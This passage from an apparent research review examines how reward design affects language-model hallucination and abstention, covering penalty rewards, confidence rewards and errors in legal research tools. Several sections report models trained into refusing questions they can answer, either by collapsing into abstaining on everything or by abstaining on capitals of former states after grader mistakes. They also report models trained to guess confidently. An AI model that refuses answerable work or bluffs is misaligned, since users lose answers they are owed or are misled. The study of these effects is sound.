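These models responded much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. A rise in abstention when a rule appears therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. The frontier models did abstain more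 as the threshold rose, which is better evidence, but simply mentioning abstention could explain some of the difference between their results with and without a rule.

Moon then removed the need for a model to judge how likely its answer was to be correct. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. This result is hard to interpret for two of the four model families, because those models weighed their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. But the OLMo 3 models relied mainly on the stated probability and still hardly responded to the threshold, so missing information cannot fully explain their behavior.

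The models' limited information about their own accuracy improved scores when a program outside the model applied the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, adjusted the resulting probability to match the model's actual accuracy, and gave the answer only when the adjusted figure exceeded the threshold. At a penalty of 1, this earned about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 when the models themselves chose whether to use the "I abstain" line. Perfect selection would have earned 47. At a penalty of 3, the gain over always abstaining shrank to about 5 points, and at 9 it almost vanished. The adjustment also required marked answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the method scored below zero at a penalty of 3.

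An earlier study of larger models reached a similar result. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that abstention hardly changed. They then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. None of the ten scored above zero, so better decisions would have avoided much of the loss but would not have made answering worthwhile. Abstention responded much less to the penalty than in the *Nature* article, but the questions were harder and the prompts different, and either could explain this.

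Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, so abstaining is always best. The prompt offers 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain changed the models' behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

Moon also asked the released versions of the four small models 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and none abstained detectably more at the higher penalty. Moon presents this alongside the frontier results but not as a replication, because the models, questions and grader all differ. OLMo 2 32B, a larger open model, was an exception to the pattern of negative scores, earning about 33 points per 100 trivia questions at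 a stated penalty of 3.

### A penalty in the prompt and a penalty in training

The incentive explanation concerns how scoring affects a model during development. Stating a penalty in the prompt changes the input but not the weights, so all four frontier models still had whatever habits they had learned in training. Appending a sentence to a question is a weak test of whether different training would have produced different habits.

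The negative scores are therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute. If binary rewards taught the models to answer whenever they had any chance of being right, a stated rule should undo that habit only partly. If the models lacked a good enough signal of whether they were right, they should also fail at high thresholds. Only training under a penalty can distinguish these explanations, because it gives the model many chances to learn how its signal relates to being right.

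Even if stating the rule had worked, it would have been of limited use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained well only when the prompt included a threshold would still guess in ordinary conversation.

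## Models retrained with rewards that penalise wrong answers

If models have no usable signal of when they are wrong, training them with a penalty for wrong answers should reduce right and wrong answers by the same proportion. Santosh Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that Kalai and colleagues favour such a penalty in post-training. Several groups have tested such rewards on open models, mostly with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

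If a retrained model gives fewer false answers, it may have become better at telling which of its answers are correct. But training could instead have changed only how confident the model must be before it answers, or taught it a crude rule about topics, such as treating the birthdays of obscure people as unknown. If a better confidence threshold reduces errors, that refutes the claim that models have no signal of when they are wrong, but the threshold can't remove errors that the signal misses. A rule about topics helps only while the topic is a good guide to what the model knows.

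### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same question and makes above-average replies more likely.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. Under a binary reward they score the same, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-valued reward the average is −0.5, so the abstention is above average and becomes more probable. If the group instead contains two correct answers and one abstention, the average is about 0.67 and the abstention becomes less probable. The three-valued reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model tends to get wrong and discourages it on questions the model tends to get right.

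Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. As a comparison, they also trained each model with a binary reward, which comes close to the ideal experiment of changing only the reward. Another comparison, R-Tuning, replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had failed in all 256 attempts, then trained the model to imitate the edited answers. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models answered from memory.

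| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −21 |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −27 |
| Llama, imitation | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −14 |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +11 |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | −39 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | −42 |
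| Qwen, imitation | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | −2 |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | +6 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in both models, as the incentive explanation predicts. The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by much more than random abstention would explain. Llama trained with the three-valued reward gave 31 right and about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. If the binary-reward version had abstained at random until it answered the same number of questions, it would have given about 19 right and 33 wrong. Qwen trained with the three-valued reward gave 19 right and 13 wrong, compared with about 9 right and 22 wrong if its binary-reward version had abstained at random.

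Llama abstained almost as often after imitation training as it did after training with the three-valued reward, but it gave 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Imitating the reference answers alone cut Llama's accuracy to 24.8%, so part of the gap comes from worse answers rather than worse decisions about when to abstain. Either way, Ackermann and Emanuilov's imitation test on Gemma was a poor guide to what training with a reward can do.

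Training on CRAG carried over unevenly to the other sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, Llama trained with the three-valued reward got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, while the version trained with the binary reward got 16.4% right and 83.6% wrong. The three-valued version was therefore selective about which questions it answered, but abstaining on every question would still have scored higher. On school mathematics, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised accuracy. The imitation-trained model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, which was far too often, since it had solved 83% of them before training.

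Wei and colleagues also report that the trained model abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions, and they take this as evidence that it recognises its knowledge boundary. Almost no method answered these questions correctly, so a model that always abstained would have done even better. The totals in the table are stronger evidence because they also account for the questions the model stopped answering correctly after training.

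### How the reward sets the cut-off

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of r and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
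|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 removed about one right answer and 7.5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.75 removed about six right answers and fewer than four wrong ones. About 63% of the answers lost in the second step were right, as one would expect if the model had stopped giving answers with a chance of being right between 0.5 and 0.75. The reward seems to have moved a cut-off along a ranking of answers by reliability.

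*TIAR* (2026) criticises the three-valued reward for fixing the threshold at 0.5 whatever the difficulty of the question. It proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1, when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all succeed. This leaves the threshold at 0.5. If p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, abstaining would earn 1 − 2p and answering would earn 2p − 1 on average, which are equal at p = 0.5. The proposal does double the difference between the two rewards, which strengthens the incentive to answer questions that are clearly easy and to abstain on those that are clearly too hard.

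Training a single model to adjust to different thresholds has been harder. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with the threshold in the prompt and a matching penalty for wrong answers in the reward. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by only two percentage points, about as much as in a control whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold. According to Moon, earlier studies had similar trouble.

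Terven and colleagues also report an earlier comparison of penalty and binary rewards in three models, which they scored at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty reward gave higher scores for all three models on both question sets, but only one of the six scores, for Qwen3-14B on trivia, was above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. In the other five cases, the gain over the binary reward is therefore not evidence that the models abstained on the right questions.

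### Ordinary training removes abstention

The opposite experiment takes a model that sometimes abstains and trains it with an ordinary accuracy reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four models and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models abstained less often on a separate set of unanswerable word problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from abstaining on 30% of them to 8%.

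They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made through changes such as deleting a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. The model being trained earned a point for abstaining on an unanswerable problem or answering an ordinary one correctly, and nothing otherwise. The table compares the two training mixtures.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable mathematics | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics |
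|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, when its average abstention rate on such questions rose to about 90%. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced some models' accuracy. With half the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from 36% to 25%.

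Within mathematics the new abstentions were selective, because the models still solved most of the school problems they had solved before. The factual test included no answerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The 99% score on factual questions might therefore reflect a general ability to spot unanswerable questions or a crude rule based on topic.

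This experiment also does not test whether a model can distinguish what it has stored from what it has not, because careful reading of the text is enough to identify an unanswerable problem. On answerable problems the reward stayed binary, so guessing was still the better strategy when a model could not solve one. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy rewards suppress abstention and that training can restore it, but only weak evidence against the objection, which concerns questions that have an answer the model has not stored.

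*Abstain-R1* (2026) found that training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions can also make a model too cautious. When abstaining on an answerable question carried no penalty, accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 for such abstentions worked better than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on the unanswerable questions.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A different design has the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

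reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The first term rewards correctness. The second, the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when right and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Other statements earn less on average:

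| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so for any p the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give its most probable answer.

The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would incur no penalty, while an answer given with an honest confidence of 70% would lose 0.21 on average. Even with that term, if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate error.

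Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the relevant ones. They then tested the model on the same task and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The table compares the results of this reward with those of a binary one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence.

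| Reward and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary, probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Binary, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
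| Confidence reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After binary training, the probability the model assigned to its answer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence did not. With the confidence reward, stated confidence scored 0.69 on this measure on the training task, slightly below the 0.72 already achieved by output probabilities. The reward gave the model a way to express a signal that the binary-trained model also had, and it greatly improved calibration.

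The result is more favourable on unfamiliar tasks, where 0.68 is clearly above every other measure in the comparison. The model may have learned to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones better, perhaps because it reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number. Prompting the binary-trained model to reason in the same way reduced its calibration error on these tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

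The mathematics results are weaker. The model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.78 and 0.55 for a separate classifier. A short phase of supervised training beforehand raised the model's figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A developer could make a model abstain by withholding any answer whose stated confidence falls below a threshold. This would work well on the original task. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence is off by an average of 0.21, so answers given with a confidence of 0.75 could easily be right only about half the time.

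### Runs that end in abstaining on everything

A penalty can also train a model never to answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering every question would lose points on average, most of the early feedback on answering is negative. Because the same weights influence the decision on every question, the model becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too. As it answers less, it has fewer chances to be rewarded for correct answers.

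Training usually includes a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from the usual form of this term weakens by the same factor as the reward signal, so it can't stop the model from drifting away. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The common practice of dividing scores by their spread within a group can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. If one of eight replies is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A correct answer in its place would get +√7. Once answers become rare, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1, whatever penalty the developer set.

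The proofs concern a simplified model of the decision to answer, and Che and colleagues say the strongest one does not cover an ordinary transformer. But they did reproduce the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering later recovered.

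*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports the same all-or-nothing pattern in school mathematics. Before retraining, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. When the penalty was a quarter higher, the retrained model still answered 94% of the problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% now needed to break even. At four times the original break-even penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering within 40 to 80 training steps. It presumably gave up many problems that it solved nearly every time.

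Small changes in the reward can determine whether a model becomes usefully cautious or stops answering altogether. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions made Granite 3.3 2B abstain on all of them. The same reward made Qwen3 4B abstain on 41% and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, by contrast, the training failed because the models said "I don't know" so rarely that the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Terven and colleagues similarly point out that if every reply in a group is an answer, their penalty lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change how the replies compare with each other.

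A collapsed model behaves exactly as the objection predicts for a model with no signal. But Che and colleagues' model could still solve the questions it skipped, and they attribute the collapse to the training method. They recommend having the model always report a confidence, so that it keeps getting feedback, and applying the threshold afterwards, much as Damani and colleagues' reward allows.

### Capitals of states that no longer exist

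In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) present evidence that a reward can teach a rule about topics. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or abstain. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and an abstention earned 0.5, which is again equivalent to a penalty of 1. The grader was an answer key in some runs and another language model in others.

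Before retraining, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After retraining with one strict judge, it abstained on 98% of them, although none had appeared in the retraining data. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had abstained on.

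The cause was a few grading decisions. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance set the verdicts on these twelve by hand and changed nothing else. In a version that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, the model abstained on 5% of the unseen capitals when they accepted all twelve answers and on 90% when they rejected all twelve. It abstained on 2% when the answer key itself was the grader.

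Training can therefore teach a shortcut that would make an improvement misleading, and overall accuracy and abstention rates don't reveal it. In this case, the shortcut appeared when the grader was systematically wrong about a category, and the penalty alone didn't create it. On one question set, the wrong rejections were instead scattered over all topics. The answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers because their wording didn't match, and four of six Qwen runs ended up abstaining on every question.

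### Comparing the gain with the signal measured beforehand

Yue and Vance also measured how much of the improvement was possible without retraining. They sampled 32 answers to each new question from the original model and counted it as abstaining on the questions where its answers agreed least, choosing as many questions as the retrained model had abstained on. They scored both models on a scale where an abstention earns 50 and a right answer earns 100.

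Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower on average than this simple rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points higher than the rule, and those whose judge could see the reference answer scored 1.0 point higher. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance. A linear probe on the untrained model's hidden states, fitted to the same 750 labelled questions, scored within 0.4 points of the models trained with the key on two question sets and four to six points above them on the third.

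Training raised Qwen's score on popular-entity questions from 65.3 to 71.4 and Llama's from 80.7 to 83.7. But almost all of this gain matched a signal that could be measured before training. Training is still useful because the model can now do in one attempt what previously took 32 samples and a vote.

The researchers also trained the model without an outside grader. They rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model agreed on, and for abstaining when no answer reached 20. On average, this scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. It did worse for Qwen on trivia, where the model was so overconfident that even answers shared by 28 samples were wrong more often than right. A reward based on a model's own agreement adds no new facts, so its success is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no usable signal.

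Terven and colleagues' newer experiments on Qwen3-14B support the same conclusion. The table compares their best-scoring reinforcement-learning variant with two filters that leave the original model's answers unchanged. One filter uses the probability the model assigns to "True" for its own answer, adjusted using marked examples. The other is a selector they trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The figures are averages of the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

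| Method | Right, trivia | Wrong, trivia | Score, trivia | Right, NQ-Open | Wrong, NQ-Open | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 45% | 34% | −14.1 | 15% | 42% | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22% | 6% | +0.9 | 5% | 5% | −2.3 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 16% | 5% | +2.4 | 4% | 7% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 26% | 4% | +4.2 | 5% | 4% | −1.2 |

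Reinforcement learning did about as well as the filter on a signal the model already had. Results varied between runs, and none of the tested changes to the training recipe gave a consistent gain. The selector did improve discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.65 to 0.79 on NQ-Open, a question set it had not trained on. But on NQ-Open it still scored lower than abstaining on every question, mainly because the model was so rarely right.

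The selector's success suggests that a model can have more information about its errors than a penalty reward usually teaches it to use. The selector learned from a direct label on each answer, which may be easier to use than a score that also depends on whether the model chose to answer. Yue and Vance also trained for only 120 steps and strongly constrained the model to stay close to the original, so longer training could achieve more. Moon cites one study in which models trained for a single high penalty did better than an external threshold.

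An accuracy reward doesn't always destroy the signal either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that training for accuracy had mixed effects on AUROC, but the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors improved in 28 of 36 cases, often because the model got more answers right. This fits the result from Damani and colleagues' model trained with a binary reward, whose output probabilities were still informative after its stated confidence had become worthless.

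Confident errors remain difficult for all of these methods. Yue and Vance examined wrong answers given in at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model. Trained models abstained on 24% to 45% of these, while the voting rule caught at most 26%. But the trained models also abstained on right answers with equally strong agreement, which were six times as common as the wrong ones, and there was no net gain with any grader. The first objection still largely holds for these errors, which resemble the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues' probe could barely separate from correct answers.

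## False answers from failed recall and misused documents

Penalising wrong answers in training did little to reduce the errors that models repeat with confidence. Some critics say many such errors are failures of recall or reading rather than guesses. If so, "I don't know" would be only the second-best response, because the model had already learned the correct answer or had it in a document.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

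A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether a model never learned a fact or failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish the two. For example, a model may have learned that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction, and the model had to answer each correctly more than half the time. They ran the recall test on 13 models, with and without "thinking",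 where the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Small models more often lack the fact. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

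Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited fifth | Most visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts as the popular ones, but it recalled far fewer of them. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, and it doesn't include a stranger's birthday. The recall standard is also strict. A model that reliably answers three of the four questions still fails, so the failure rate on any single question would be lower.

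Binary grading can't explain why a model fails to recall a stored fact, because recalling it would have earned a point. But it may explain why the model answers anyway. A wrong name given after a failed recall can be both a retrieval error and a guess. Calderon and colleagues did not set out to measure how often models would abstain after a failed recall. They prompted the models for a short answer and nothing else, and left abstentions out of their scores.

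A consistency check would detect some of these failures, such as when a model names the right band in only three of eight attempts, but it would miss a wrong name that the model repeats every time.

Abstaining is often the wrong remedy for failed recall. In reasoning models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Suppose a model fails to recall 30 stored facts and thinking would recover 18 of them. Training it to abstain on all 30 would avoid 30 errors but lose 18 correct answers.

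But thinking takes time and computation, so a developer would want the model to use it only when direct recall is likely to fail. This requires the same kind of internal signal as abstaining. If the signal indicated that an answer was probably wrong, the model could think more, and then abstain if the answer still looked doubtful.

Showing the model candidate answers may also help, since the models tested could recognise answers that they had trouble producing. All but one of the 13 did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. In multiple-choice form, nine did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

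### Confident errors about facts the model knows

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the correct answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. Its main experiments used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They asked each model every question six times, once having it pick the most probable word at each step and five times with some randomness. They treated a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and few questions fell in between.

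They then asked the known questions again, adding different text before each one. Some versions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

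The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied across several sampled answers. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones and called any error above it certain. A "certain" error therefore looks like a correct answer on that measure, but the model may have assigned it a probability below 90%.

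Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. The table combines the published rates for Mistral 7B, using neutral prompts and the probability measure. The rates come from slightly different sets of prompts, so the results are approximate.

| Mistral 7B, per 100 questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
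| Known, still answered correctly | 61.4 | 28.3 |
| Known, wrong with low certainty | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Known, wrong with high certainty | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Right in some of the six attempts | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Right in none of the six attempts | 31.8 | 64.2 |

High-certainty errors about known facts occurred in about one question in a hundred. Questions classed as unknown were far more common, but they probably include both facts the model lacked and facts it failed to recall. Six attempts at one wording aren't enough to distinguish the two, and Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may store a fact but consistently fail to produce it.

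To check their classification, they used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it answers. The vector points from the average state for wrong answers towards the average state for right ones. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown questions. Because steering supplies no new facts, this gap suggests the two kinds of error do differ, even if the boundary between them is rough.

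The researchers also compared ways of preventing errors. On the certain errors, prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst, and methods that rely on the model's certainty were second worst. Probes on the hidden states did better. The best was a probe trained on a mix of examples adjusted to contain 65% certain errors, but it improved on existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

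Certainty-based methods did poorly partly because Simhi and colleagues had selected these errors for their high certainty. The result still matters for the incentive explanation, because an error penalty works by making a model withhold doubtful answers, and these answers don't look doubtful in the output.

Mistral's high-certainty errors also recurred across prompt styles more often than chance would predict. When the researchers compared pairs of prompt styles on Natural Questions, an average of 41% of the high-certainty errors made under either style occurred under both, compared with 14% for random selections of the model's errors on known questions. The model had answered all of these questions correctly under the original prompt, so asking a question in several ways could expose an error that repeated sampling of one wording would miss. It is unclear how often such errors occur in ordinary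 use, because the researchers chose the prompts to produce them.

### Legal research tools

A search tool should solve the recall problem by giving the model the relevant text. Midwest Frontier AI's *Hallucination Scoring & Old AP Test Scoring*, a blog post about the OpenAI preprint, finds merit in the incentive explanation and supports penalties for wrong guesses. But it adds that the explanation doesn't seem to account for why models with access to correct sources summarise them incorrectly.

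Commercial legal research tools are a good test because they search large collections of legal documents and their makers advertised them as a cure for hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*, registered them publicly in advance, and put them to three of these tools in the spring of 2024. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave correct information without citing legal authority.

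The researchers then compared the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool had retrieved to find likely causes. One response could have several causes. In the table, "inapplicable authority" means, for example, a source from the wrong court or a case that a later court had overruled.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
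| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | ≈18% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinations* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was retrieving the wrong material. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI also retrieved the wrong material when asked whether a court should dismiss a negligence lawsuit over a plane crash, returning documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases.

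Westlaw's tool more often found useful material but misinterpreted it. It reported that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. In describing a lawsuit about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant company's statement about players' property rights as the court's own view.

Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake when asked whether, in one group of US states, the law could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. It answered yes, but cited an article according to which the region's appeals court had struck down the federal law against such people possessing guns.

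These are the errors the blog post describes. Checking that the cited case exists would catch an invented reference but not these errors. Binary grading does not explain them either, since an accurate reading would have scored higher.

Length accounts for some of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If Westlaw made errors at Lexis+ AI's rate per word, about 26% of its answers would contain a hallucination, compared with the actual 33%.

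Ask Practical Law AI shows that frequent abstention doesn't make the remaining answers reliable. It gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, yet nearly half of its complete responses contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues attribute the many incomplete responses to the tool's small document collection, which contains articles by the company's lawyers but not cases or statutes.

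The researchers made informed judgements about the causes, because they could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages it gave to the model. The companies have had more than two years to improve their products, so these rates do not describe the tools now on sale.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

Legal questions are unusually hard to research, but Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied more generally what models do when the supplied passages lack the information they need. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

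People labelled 115 difficult questions by whether the accompanying passages gave sufficient context, which they did for 63 questions and did not for 52. The table gives the results for five models of the time, and the remaining answers were abstentions. The break-even penalty is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is higher than this, abstaining on the whole group scores higher than answering.

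| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Break-even penalty | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 5.9 | 9.6% | 40.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 6.5 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 1.5 |
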